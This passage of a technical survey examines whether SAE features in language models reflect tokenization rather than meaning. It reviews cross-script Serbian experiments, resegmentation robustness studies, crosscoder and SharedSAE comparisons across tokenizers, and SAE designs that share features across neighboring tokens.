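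This experiment avoids the full-stop problem because it uses the last token of the word itself, which differs between scripts. But it doesn't involve SAEs, and two vectors can lead to the same translation while activating partly different features. The prompts also contained only simple words. The result supports a shared representation of meaning but doesn't rule out separate features for script.

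The studies also applied SAEs to different parts of the model, Karne to the residual stream and the romanization study to the MLPs. The MLPs may be doing script-specific work while a shared meaning remains available in the residual stream. That would probably lower the overlap, but no one seems to have tested this by applying the same selection rule to both kinds of SAE.

Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. Karne's main results come from a model with 27 billion parameters, while the largest model in the romanization study has 9 billion. Overlap in the romanization study rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, and it also rose with model size in Karne's first study.

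### Does any of this isolate tokenization?

Karne argues that tokenization doesn't drive the Serbian results, because the difference in token count between the two scripts hardly predicts how much the features overlap. In the larger study, the Cyrillic version of a sentence had between 3 fewer and 19 more tokens than the Latin version. This difference had a correlation of −0.17 with the overlap, so it accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. The first study found no significant correlation.

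These checks don't rule out every effect of tokenization. They compare sentence pairs with large and small differences in token count, but the tokens themselves differ in almost every pair. If replacing the tokens lowered every overlap by 0.2, the correlation would still be zero. Token counts also don't show where the boundaries fall. A sentence could have 40 tokens in each script, with its names intact in one and badly split in the other. Finally, Karne averaged the overlap over all layers, which could hide an effect limited to the early ones, where models reassemble split words.

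Karne doesn't report a similar check for the label misses, where tokenization is a more plausible cause. The miss rates increase in the same order as the number of tokens per word. Unfortunately, they also increase as the amount of text available for training falls, which is Karne's preferred explanation:

| Version | Tokens per word | Estimated share of web pages | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
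| English (reworded, for misses) | 1.24 | 40–45% | 10.1% |
| Russian | 1.88 | 6–7% | 15.3% |
| Serbian Latin | 1.98 | 0.14–0.19% | 22.2% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 2.26 | 0.06–0.08% | 26.1% |

The shares for the two Serbian scripts combine Serbian's total share of 0.2 to 0.27 percent with a 2016 estimate that about 70 percent of Serbian text online is in Latin script. The first study had assumed that people use the two scripts about equally. None of these figures measures the composition of Gemma's training data.

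Training frequency and tokenization aren't independent, because a tokenizer that merges common strings will usually split rarer forms into more pieces. The order of only four versions isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Russian and Serbian Latin have nearly the same number of tokens per word but quite different miss rates, which favors training frequency. But Karne also used Russian paraphrases to select the features, which gives Russian an advantage.

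At layer 16, the features miss Cyrillic text about as often as Latin text, which suggests that the model does reassemble Cyrillic words in its early layers. The gap in miss rates opens in later layers, and the feature overlap between the scripts also falls sharply near the output. This is probably because the model is preparing its next token, which will usually be in the same script as the sentence.

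Latin letters may have a special role at this stage. Saji and colleagues found that models often represent a word in Latin letters shortly before writing it in another script, although they didn't see this for Chinese. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) similarly describes the Latin script as occupying a broad region of a model's activation space, while other scripts form local clusters. Neither study examined Serbian label misses, so any link to them is speculative.

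The SAE itself could also cause some of the misses. Its training loss favors common patterns, so if its training text contained little Serbian Cyrillic, it may have learned encoders and thresholds that suit English better. The model could then represent the concept equally well in both scripts while the feature detects it in only one. A linear probe trained on the same activations could test this, as probes did for the "starts with S" feature.

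The Serbian results are good evidence that many features still fire when nearly all earlier tokens are replaced. The label misses show that some don't, but changing the alphabet changes the characters, the token boundaries and the amount of relevant training text all at once. An experiment to isolate the effect of the boundaries has to move them while keeping the characters the same.

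## What happens when the same text is cut into different tokens?

Resegmenting a text (cutting the same string into different tokens) is the most direct test for a tokenization artifact because it leaves the script, words and meaning unchanged.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compare resegmentation with typos. A typo also moves token boundaries, but it can obscure a word or turn it into a different one, so it's harder to say why the model's output changed. Resegmentation avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged, but it isn't necessarily less disruptive. On 164 short programming tasks, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct succeeded more often when the instructions contained typos than when they were resegmented, although it's hard to make the two changes equal in size.

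### Counting and sampling segmentations

A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each can be a token boundary or not, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, or 512 for the ten letters of "revolution". Most of these are impossible because every piece has to be a token in the vocabulary. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this word with a toy vocabulary that contains the single letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". This vocabulary allows only nine segmentations, which are the whole word and the eight ways of either keeping each of "re", "ol" and "ution" whole or splitting it into letters.

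A sentence can be tokenized in far more ways than a single word because the choices for its words multiply. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) puts the number at around 10⁶⁰ for a typical Gujarati sentence with Gemma 3's tokenizer, but only about 13 with Qwen3's, which already cuts Gujarati almost as finely as it can.

Researchers therefore draw segmentations at random. The obvious method is to pick a token, cut it into two smaller tokens, and repeat. Steger and colleagues show that this produces some segmentations more often than others and can't produce some at all. In one of their examples, "re", "vol" and "ution" are tokens but "revol" and "volution" aren't, so no series of two-way cuts leads to re|vol|ution.

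Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, avoid both problems by counting first. Let W(i) be the number of ways to complete a word from position i:

W(i) = Σ W(j), summed over every j for which the characters from i to j form a token

At the end of the word, W is 1. From position i, the sampler chooses a next piece that ends at j with probability W(j)/W(i). These fractions cancel to 1/W(0) when multiplied along a path, so every segmentation is equally likely. In the toy example, four of the nine segmentations begin with "re", four with "r", and one is the whole word, so the sampler chooses these first pieces with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

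Sampling segmentations uniformly fragments text heavily, because most segmentations have many pieces. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) report in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that it multiplied the number of tokens by 3.6 on average. To control fragmentation, Jain and colleagues resegment each token with a fixed probability, while Steger and colleagues fix the number of extra cuts. Zheng and colleagues cut only inside canonical tokens, but Ghosh and Jyothi's sampler can also create tokens that cross the boundaries between them.

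### How well do models read resegmented text?

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in responding to requests, on resegmented questions from 20 benchmarks. None had been trained on unusual segmentations. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average.

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
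| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that did better on ordinary text also kept more of their performance, and cutting the text into smaller pieces generally hurt performance more. The percentages overstate how much ability the models kept, because they don't subtract what a model would get by guessing. On a set of easy science questions, most with four options, OLMo-2 fell from 85 to 36 percent correct when it received the text as single characters. It kept 43 percent of its score, but only about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

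Changing the token boundaries sometimes improved the model's performance. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100|000|0. When the researchers grouped digits from the right instead, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 37 to 70 percent. The model's computation evidently depends on how a number is split into tokens.

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, seemed to fail completely. After a question split into single characters, they wrote words like "Yoou" and "haviin", though the response sometimes still fitted the question. Most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction tuning and depended on a template that marks the request and the response as separate turns. Without the template, common English words fell from 79 to 7 percent of the words generated.

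Base models can still read such text. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated a resegmented word 91 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 92 percent. But neither could reliably tell a resegmented word from a misspelled one (they scored 48 and 56 percent, where guessing gives 50). Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions understand the text but treat it as full of misspellings. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to respond fluently however the request is written.

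On this account, instruction tuning explains the model's fluent responses more than its ability to recognize words. If an SAE is trained on a base model, the activations it receives for resegmented text should therefore also represent the recovered words, perhaps along with signs of misspelling.

### Which languages suffer most?

English may be an unusually easy case. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi reported that, across 27 languages and six tasks, random segmentation reduced average performance by 24 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent in Qwen3-8B and 10 percent in Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the text into single characters reduced it by 41, 16 and 21 percent, respectively.

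As the text was cut into smaller tokens, all three models' accuracy stayed relatively stable in English. Qwen3's accuracy fell most in languages such as Basque, Dutch and Hungarian, while Gemma 3 did especially badly in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. Llama's accuracy also fell sharply in German, French and Portuguese, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training text.

Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences between languages to fragmentation. Languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into more pieces tend to be more sensitive to further changes. Among individual questions, more fragmented ones were much more likely to fail after resegmentation in English (a regression coefficient of −1.11), but the effect was only about an eighth as large in Basque (−0.14). More fragmented languages also tend to have less training text, and the study doesn't separate the effects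 of the two.

The relationship has to break down at the extreme, because text that a tokenizer already cuts into tiny pieces can be cut in few other ways. Qwen3's accuracy on Gujarati science questions fell only from 54.3 to 52.6 percent. Gemma 3's tokenizer leaves many more ways to cut Bengali text, and accuracy there fell from 65.6 to 53.8 percent.

Longer inputs can't explain the whole loss. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with segmentations at most 5 percent longer than the canonical one. Accuracy hardly changed in English (88.0 to 87.9 percent), but it fell from 77.3 to 74.2 percent in Croatian and from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian. It's unclear how much length contributes, because a segmentation with nearly the same number of tokens probably also moves fewer boundaries.

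### What survives inside the model?

If a model still answers correctly when the text is tokenized differently, some of its internal activity must represent the meaning. But a correct answer doesn't show which features still activate, since it may need only a few of them. A feature for "told" could fail to activate when the word is split into "to" and "ld", while other features represent the rest of the sentence. The features most likely to fail are the ones that *Tokenized SAEs* links to common tokens, especially in early layers, where the model hasn't yet combined the pieces of split words.

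*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's vectors come to resemble the canonical tokens when the input is single characters. The paper compared the vector at each position with every token's input embedding, and counted a token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. The table shows results at each model's best layer across four question-answering benchmarks.

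| Model | Canonical tokens recovered | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |

The method recovered most tokens in Gemma's early layers, but many of Llama's only in its middle and late layers. Removing the recovered tokens' directions from early layers onwards substantially reduced accuracy, so the models do use this information. But Qwen answered about as well as Gemma even though the method recovered only about half of its tokens. A feature that detects a token's usual direction could therefore miss many words in Qwen even when the model answers well.

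Other measurements suggest that features are most likely to survive resegmentation in middle layers. Jain and colleagues measured how far resegmentation moved the vector at the end of a prompt in OLMo-2-7B. During pretraining, this displacement grew in the last layer and shrank in every other layer they report, but it never disappeared. The growth in the last layer is hard to interpret because the final step only normalizes the vector from the layer before. *TokDrift* (2025) compares the vectors for computer code before and after small rewrites that change its tokens, and also finds them most similar in middle layers. Those rewrites alter the text slightly, so they are a less strict test.

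The closest thing to a test of SAE features is an experiment with a linear probe. Wolf and colleagues trained a probe to sort canonically segmented prompts into six topics, then applied it unchanged to random segmentations. Accuracy fell from 76 to 57 percent. Always choosing the most common topic would give 35 percent, so the probe lost almost half of its advantage over that baseline. An SAE's encoder also uses fixed directions learned from canonically segmented text, so its features could fail in the same way.

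This evidence is limited. The probe covered one model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and a small set of prompts from a safety benchmark, since the paper is mainly about whether safety behavior stays the same when text is resegmented. The probe also read only the last layer, so a probe in the middle of the model might have done better.

A small average displacement doesn't guarantee that a particular feature is preserved. In one experiment, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that resegmented prompts produced vectors closer to the canonical ones, removing about three quarters of the distance in the final layer. But a probe for a different property was still about as unreliable as before on segmentations chosen to mislead the model.

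### How to measure features on resegmented text

No published work seems to measure SAE features on resegmented text. Karne's Serbian experiments come closest, but they change the characters as well as the tokens. An experiment that changes only the tokens would be fairly easy to run, since it needs just an existing model, an existing SAE and a way to sample segmentations.

The two versions have different numbers of tokens, so the researcher has to match positions by the characters they cover. Yang and colleagues already group characters this way, according to the canonical token they belong to. For "The revolution began", the comparison might look like this:

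| Characters | Canonical | Resegmented | Positions to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The | The | "The" with "The" |
| revolution | revolution | re + vol + ution | "revolution" with "ution" |
| began | began | began | "began" with "began" |

Models assemble a split word at its last token, so the fair comparison for "revolution" is "ution". If a new token spans an old boundary, the researcher can match whole words instead, because tokens rarely cross a space. The positions "re" and "vol" have no counterpart, but features that newly fire there should count as possible false alarms.

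A simple score for each feature is

retention = words that activate it in both versions / words that activate it in the canonical version

If a feature fires on 200 words in canonical text and still fires on 150 of them after resegmentation, its retention is 0.75. Like the Jaccard overlap, retention does not measure how strongly a feature fires and should be compared with a baseline from unrelated words.

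Extra tokens also shift the positions of later words and increase the number of tokens attention can draw on. The researcher could control for this by splitting earlier words instead of the measured word, adding the same number of tokens. If retention were 0.95 in this control but 0.60 when the measured word is split, most of the loss would come from splitting that word, not from the added length. Segmentations with the same number of tokens as the canonical one, like those in the study of 27 languages, would provide a second check.

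As in the proposed test for morphemes, a feature's failure to activate is informative only if the model recovered the word. If the model did recover it and a linear probe for the concept still works on the same vectors, the feature is missing information that the model has. Comparing resegmented words with real misspellings in their canonical segmentation would show whether resegmentation activates the same features as a typo.

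A test of which features survive different segmentations should cover many sentences. Wolf and colleagues made 526 single cuts in 20 sentences and measured how each cut changed the probability of a chosen continuation. The median cut lowered the probability by about 10 percent, 39 percent of cuts raised it, and the most harmful cut reduced it by a factor of more than 50. With up to 20 cuts per sentence, differences between sentences accounted for 43 percent of the variation, and the choice of cuts accounted for 21 percent. If features behave similarly, testing many segmentations of only a few sentences would give misleading results.

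## Do models with different tokenizers learn the same features?

Tokenizing the same text in different ways shows how a trained model handles unfamiliar tokens, but not which features it would have learned if it had been trained with another tokenizer. To find that out, researchers have to compare separate models trained with different tokenizers. Two features match if they fire at the same places in a text, which is hard to check when the models split the text into different tokens. For example, "1989" may be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another.

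Researchers have worked around this problem and found many features that models with different tokenizers share. But their method leaves out many of the positions where the tokenizers disagree, so it probably makes tokenization look less important than it is.

### Matching text instead of tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The two models in each pair have different tokenizers. To match positions, the researchers' procedure goes through both token sequences in parallel:

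1. Skip whitespace and special tokens.
2. Turn each model's current token back into text. If the two texts are the same, pair the two positions and move on.
3. If they differ, add the next token to the shorter text and compare again.
4. When the texts match, pair the last token of one span with the last token of the other, and drop the earlier tokens.
5. If the texts never match, stop and keep only the pairs up to that point.

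If one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure first compares "1989" with "198". Because "198" is shorter, it adds "9", and the texts match. It then pairs "1989" in one model with "9" in the other and drops "198". Using the last token makes sense because models combine the pieces of a split word there.

The result is slightly different with the actual models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that Qwen3's tokenizer gives every digit its own token. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so for "1989" the procedure would pair Llama's "198" with Qwen's "8" and Llama's "9" with Qwen's final "9", leaving out Qwen's first two digits.

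The procedure reached the end of 992 out of 1,000 text samples for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for the other pair. Most failures involved chat text with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. These success rates are per sample, so they don't show how many token positions the procedure dropped along the way.

Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four models and did count tokens. In 93 percent of 4 million matched spans, all four tokenizers encoded the text as a single token. The matched positions made up 91 to 93 percent of each model's tokens. Some of the rest were whitespace and special tokens, but the figures imply that 4 to 7 percent of tokens were earlier pieces of multi-token spans.

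These numbers come from English educational web pages, where the four tokenizers evidently agree most of the time, so an average over all matched positions mostly describes places where tokenization makes no difference. Artifacts are most likely where the tokenizers disagree, and the procedure drops many of those positions. For example, if one tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian" and another splits it into "Liber" and "tarian", the procedure pairs "arian" with "tarian" and leaves out "Libert" and "Liber". The dictionary trains only on matched positions, so it can't learn a feature for either omitted piece from this word.

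The last position is also where two models are most likely to represent the word in the same way, so the procedure works well for finding what models have in common but poorly for measuring the effect of their tokenizers.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Each feature has a separate direction in each model but a single activity, which depends on both models' vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders with 131,072 features on 100 million matched pairs of positions from the models' middle layers. Half the text came from the web and half from chat conversations.

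In an ordinary crosscoder, nearly every feature contributes something to both models' reconstructions. To look for differences, the researchers divided the dictionary in advance into shared features (S), features only for the first model (A) and features only for the second (B). Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ, summed over the features in S and A

x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ, summed over the features in S and B

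In the main experiments, S held 90 percent of the features and A and B held 5 percent each.

To test the shared features, the researchers took three vectors that change how Llama behaves. Adding one of them to Llama's activations makes its answers sycophantic, another makes them evil, and the third makes Llama invent facts. The vectors came from a different method, and no crosscoder feature was close to any of them (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). To translate a vector for Qwen, the researchers found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the same features' Qwen directions, using the similarities wᵢ as weights:

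vᴮ = Σ wᵢ dᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ

The translated vectors had similar effects on Qwen. With the third one, for example, both models made up winners of the Nobel Prize.

This is fairly good evidence that the shared features correspond across the two models, although it consists of sample answers instead of scores. It is weaker evidence that the features represent concepts, because two models can share features for punctuation and layout as easily as features for meaning. The ten features behind the third vector included some whose labels described numbered lists, colons and spaces in structured data, and formal writing.

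### Features that only one model seemed to have

The features reserved for Qwen included one for Chinese human rights issues and political dissent. Strengthening it made Qwen repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and weakening it made Qwen's answers about Tiananmen Square more truthful. DeepSeek's model had a feature much like this one, but that model is a version of Qwen3-8B, so this isn't an independent replication. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS-20B had one that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text and another that made it identify itself as ChatGPT.

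Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether such features are exclusive to one model. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to transfer a feature's direction to the other model. Then they strengthened the feature in both models and asked Anthropic's Claude to rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. All the features in the previous paragraph scored 5, the maximum.

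A feature can get the maximum score even if the other model has the concept. One Llama feature made the model write about floating islands. When Jiralerspong and Bricken used a linear map to transfer its direction to Qwen, Qwen repeated phrases like "the user is the user", and Claude gave the lowest similarity rating. Qwen can presumably represent a floating island, so the map may have missed the right direction. The researchers therefore call only the particular representation exclusive, since the other model may represent the same concept in another way.

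The researchers chose the number of exclusive features, so it is weak evidence of how much the models differ. Training tends to fill both reserved sets whether or not the models differ that much. Both sets contained features for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to get around safety rules, which one would expect to be shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the crosscoder may have failed to align these features, or that the two models produce the same behavior by different means.

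Some exclusive features could also be due to the tokenizers. One Qwen feature with the maximum score responds to numbers in calendar calculations, such as working out leap years. Qwen's tokenizer splits a year into single digits, while Llama's groups up to three digits together, so their features for years are unlikely to be identical. But a Llama feature with the same score responds to phrases about change that contain the word "into", which both tokenizers probably keep whole. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the study can't show which difference produced which feature.

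### Similar features under one tokenizer

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares only models with the same tokenizer, which avoids the problem of matching positions. It mainly compares two sizes of Pythia, Gemma 1 with Gemma 2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. These comparisons therefore don't test the effect of the tokenizer.

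They ran the same text through both models and paired each SAE feature with the feature in the other model whose activity correlated best with it. Then they compared how the paired features are arranged in the two models. One of their measures starts with the distance between every two features in one model:

Dᵢⱼ = ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖

The researchers computed the same distances for the partners in the other model and checked whether the two sets of distances rank in a similar order. For example, the measure goes up if "king" is closer to "queen" than to "carrot" in both models, even if the models use completely different axes.

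Lan and colleagues report high similarity between middle layers compared with random pairings. However, they kept a pair of features only if the five most activating tokens for each had a word in common. That rule removes bad matches, but it also favors features that depend on particular words. Two features for the same concept would fail it if one fired most strongly on "physician" and "nurse" and the other on "doctor" and "hospital".

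### One dictionary for four models

In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues tested sharing more directly, with four base models that really do use different tokenizers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Their SharedSAE has one set of 32,768 features and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. At each matched position, the models' activities are put on the same scale and added up, and the 128 features with the highest totals stay active:

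active set = TopK(Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖)

Here aₘ is the list of activations that model m's encoder computes. In half of the training steps, a single randomly chosen model selects the features.

In a crosscoder, both models' vectors together determine when a shared feature fires, so it fires for both models by design. SharedSAE can instead run on one model at a time, so researchers can check whether the same features fire for each model independently.

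Models with different tokenizers largely learn the same features. When 128 features were selected separately for each model at the same place in the text, all four models had about 59 in common on average, compared with about 3 by chance. SharedSAE explained 80.3 percent of the variance in the models' activations, only slightly less than the 83.1 percent for separate SAEs. A single label fitted all four models for 88 of the 90 features that the researchers examined. What the features do was less consistent across models. Two scores for how a feature relates to a model's input and output correlated at only about 0.5 between models.

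Part of this agreement comes from the training. The loss trains each decoder to rebuild its own model's vector from every other model's activities, which rewards features that mean the same thing in every model. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, removing this part of the loss reduced the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70. The models still selected features together, so the training encouraged agreement even in the 0.70 result.

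Ognev and colleagues ran a better test by holding out one model. They trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of held-out model, its feature activations correlated with the others' as well as if it had been included from the start, and its reconstruction was 98 percent as good as that of its own SAE. A simple encoder could find most of the features in the fourth model's activations, even though those features came from models with three other tokenizers.

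Adding Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to the full dictionary was also similarly successful. This doesn't bear on tokenization, because the model's base version was already one of the four models and uses the same tokenizer.

### Does sharing rule out dependence on tokens?

A feature that occurs in four models with four tokenizers can still be tied to a token. Different tokenizers have many tokens in common because the same strings are frequent in most English text. If all four tokenizers split "widest" before "est", all four models could have a feature for the token "est", and SharedSAE would count it as shared. Ognev and colleagues cite as evidence of sharing some rare features whose strongest activations fall on identical tokens in all four models.

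Such features don't seem to be typical, at least in the layers SharedSAE studied. For the median feature, the most common token accounted for only 12 percent of the 50 positions where the feature was strongest, and this figure was the same in all four models. But those layers are about 85 percent of the way through each model, long after the models have put most split words back together. A dictionary for the first few layers might look quite different.

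To check whether agreement was worse for some kinds of position, Ognev and colleagues grouped positions by how common the token was, by type of content, and by place in the text. Across these groups, all four models selected between 52 and 60 of the same features. None of these groupings separates the 93 percent of spans that all four tokenizers treat as one token from the 7 percent that at least one splits. That comparison would be easy to make with the same data and would be more informative about tokenization than the overall average.

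### How much should two dictionaries agree?

Any comparison between models needs a baseline, since even SAEs for the same model disagree, as the repeated training runs on GPT-2 showed. Ognev and colleagues measured the same problem by matching each feature of one SAE with the best-correlated feature of another:

| What they compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs for different models | 0.45 |
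| Separate SAEs for the same model, different random starting points | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting features alone | 0.79 |

The second row shows that even a perfect copy of the model would have given a correlation of only about 0.77, so 0.45 does not necessarily mean that models with different tokenizers have little in common. Differences between the models might explain the gap between 0.77 and 0.45, but the tokenizer is only one of several such differences. The 0.77 also comes from a single pair of SAEs for Qwen3.

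The amount of training data affects the baseline too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens for the same model. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference. An SAE can therefore be good by the usual measures and still have features that another SAE for the same model doesn't reproduce.

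Ognev and colleagues trained all their SAEs with many passes over the same 3.9 million positions. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that this is a small sample for finding reproducible features. More data might raise both the 0.45 and the 0.77, and we can't tell whether the gap between them would stay the same.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a high correlation between individual features, because two models can have the same information while their SAEs divide it up differently. A missing match is therefore poor evidence of a tokenization artifact unless features match much more often between models that share a tokenizer.

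### Models that differ only in the tokenizer

The cleanest comparison would use models that are the same in every other way. Two sets of such models now exist.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, using existing tokenizers such as those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. The models had the same architecture, sources of training text, number of training steps and starting weights, and any token that two tokenizers share began with the same embedding in both models. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text in those tokens depended on the tokenizer. It was about 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model and about 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

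They tested the models on easy questions and on altered versions of them, with changes such as typos, missing accents and unusual fonts. The measure was the share of its original accuracy that a model lost:

loss = (accuracy on original − accuracy on altered) / accuracy on original

The average loss ranged from 17 percent to 27 percent, depending on the tokenizer. TokenMonster had the smallest loss, even though its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens learned from English text and the questions were in five languages. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it encodes variants of a word more consistently. For example, many tokenizers have different tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster doesn't. However, it did worse than others on the original questions.

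Making the model larger helped surprisingly little. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average loss was 26 percent at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22 percent at 7 billion.

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) compared 46 tokenizer configurations, 44 of them custom, in models with 1.27 billion parameters. The custom tokenizers all have about 128,000 tokens but differ in the algorithm, the training text and the rules for splitting text before the algorithm runs. Meister measured properties of each tokenizer and checked which properties predicted how well the models performed.

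How evenly the text used the vocabulary was the best predictor of a model's prediction error on text in its training languages (a rank correlation of −0.80). Evenness didn't significantly predict scores on grammar or programming tests. Programming scores correlated instead with how well token boundaries matched code syntax, which Meister attributes to the handling of line breaks.

Many of the differences between tokenizers were too small to interpret. Meister retrained five configurations three or four times with different random seeds to measure chance variation. Among the best models, 19 of the 22 gaps between neighbors in the ranking were smaller than one standard deviation of this variation. Still, two models that predict text equally well may use different features, just as two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different dictionaries.

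Both papers measure performance, not features, but Meister and Altıntaş et al. have released their models. Researchers could train SAEs on several of them and compare features between models with different tokenizers, then between models with the same tokenizer but different random seeds. If the median correlation were 0.70 for the same tokenizer and 0.55 for different ones, the tokenizer would be the likely cause of the 0.15 difference. Meister's repeated runs are well suited to the same-tokenizer comparison. The TokSuite models all start from the same weights, which could make their features more alike than those of independently trained models, so the models in their baseline would need the same starting weights too.

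### What a byte-level model could add

One TokSuite model uses ByT5's tokenizer, which treats every byte as a token. English letters take one byte each, so this model reads English one letter at a time. It has no tokens for whole words or for pieces like "arian", so it can represent a word only by combining its letters.

Errors in the text also affect the byte-level model differently. Altıntaş and colleagues describe a misplaced space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Llama 3.2's tokenizer cuts the altered phrase into gü|ns|ay|ısı, which breaks up both words, while the byte-level model receives the same letters with the space in another place. The byte-level model's average loss on the altered questions was 22 percent, better than most of the models but no better than three that use ordinary subword tokens. A model that reads bytes can therefore still be sensitive to how text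 is written.

Comparing SAE features with those of a byte-level model would be unusually informative, because a feature with a close counterpart there can't depend on a subword tokenizer's token boundaries. A feature for "Libert" or for the single token "short" should have no such counterpart, although the byte-level model could have features for the same strings of letters. In scripts where a character takes several bytes, a byte-level model might have other artifacts, such as features for one byte of an Arabic letter.

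Choosing which layers to compare would be harder. Altıntaş and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ByT5 needed more layers to encode morphological information than a similar model with subword tokens. At the same depth, one model might already have a feature for a word while the other was still combining the word's letters.

The usual way of matching positions would also cause trouble, because the subword tokenizer would determine which positions of the byte-level model are compared. In "Libertarian", it would pair the token "Libert" with the letter "t", in the middle of the word, and the token "arian" with the final "n", and drop the other nine letters. Comparing only the last position of each whole word would avoid this, but it would ignore everything that happens inside the word.

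## Can a dictionary be trained to look past single tokens?

Changing a model's tokenizer means training a new model, so it takes less compute to keep the model and train its SAE differently. The per-token lookup table described earlier removes some of the incentive to learn token features. Newer designs go further by changing the SAE's input or what it is trained to predict.

Averaging activations over a span shows why a dictionary could learn to look past single tokens. Suppose a token's direction has strength 1 and occurs independently at each position with probability p. Its variance is p(1 − p) at a single position and p(1 − p)/n in the average of n positions. A topic that lasts for the whole span has the same variance in the average as at a single position. Averaging over 64 tokens therefore makes the token feature about 64 times less useful relative to the topic feature.

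The calculation overestimates how much averaging weakens the directions of words that belong to the topic. A passage about volcanoes may use "lava" ten times, so much of that token's direction remains in the average.

### Making neighboring tokens share features

Temporal SAEs still read one position at a time, but their loss rewards some features for staying similar from one token to the next. Bhalla and colleagues reserved 20 percent of the dictionary for these "high-level" features. As in a Matryoshka SAE, this part has to reconstruct the vector alone, and the whole dictionary then has to reconstruct it better. The new term is

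−log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]

Here zᵢ holds the high-level activities at one token, zᵢ′ holds those at the token before it, and s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over all token pairs in the training batch, most of which come from other texts. A feature that is always on would make every pair look alike, so it wouldn't lower this loss.

In Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B, small probes trained on the new features identified the subject of exam questions more accurately than probes trained on Matryoshka or BatchTopK features. The probes identified parts of speech about as well, and the new features' reconstruction was nearly as good. Steering with them also produced less of the token repetition that often results from strengthening an SAE feature.

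There is a trade-off between context and grammar. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbor, probes became 11 points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. Token features also remained, including one labeled "the word the" that stood out in their analysis of chat responses.

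It's also unclear how reliably the loss separates the two groups of features. On Pythia-160m, Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level features changed more smoothly than the rest (0.09 versus 0.17, where lower is smoother). *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* repeated the training on the same layer and found the opposite (0.18 versus 0.11), although the two papers agree on Gemma.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* doesn't decide in advance which features should last. It gives each feature j a learned persistence ρⱼ between 0 and 1, and the decoder reads a running state h instead of the current activity a:

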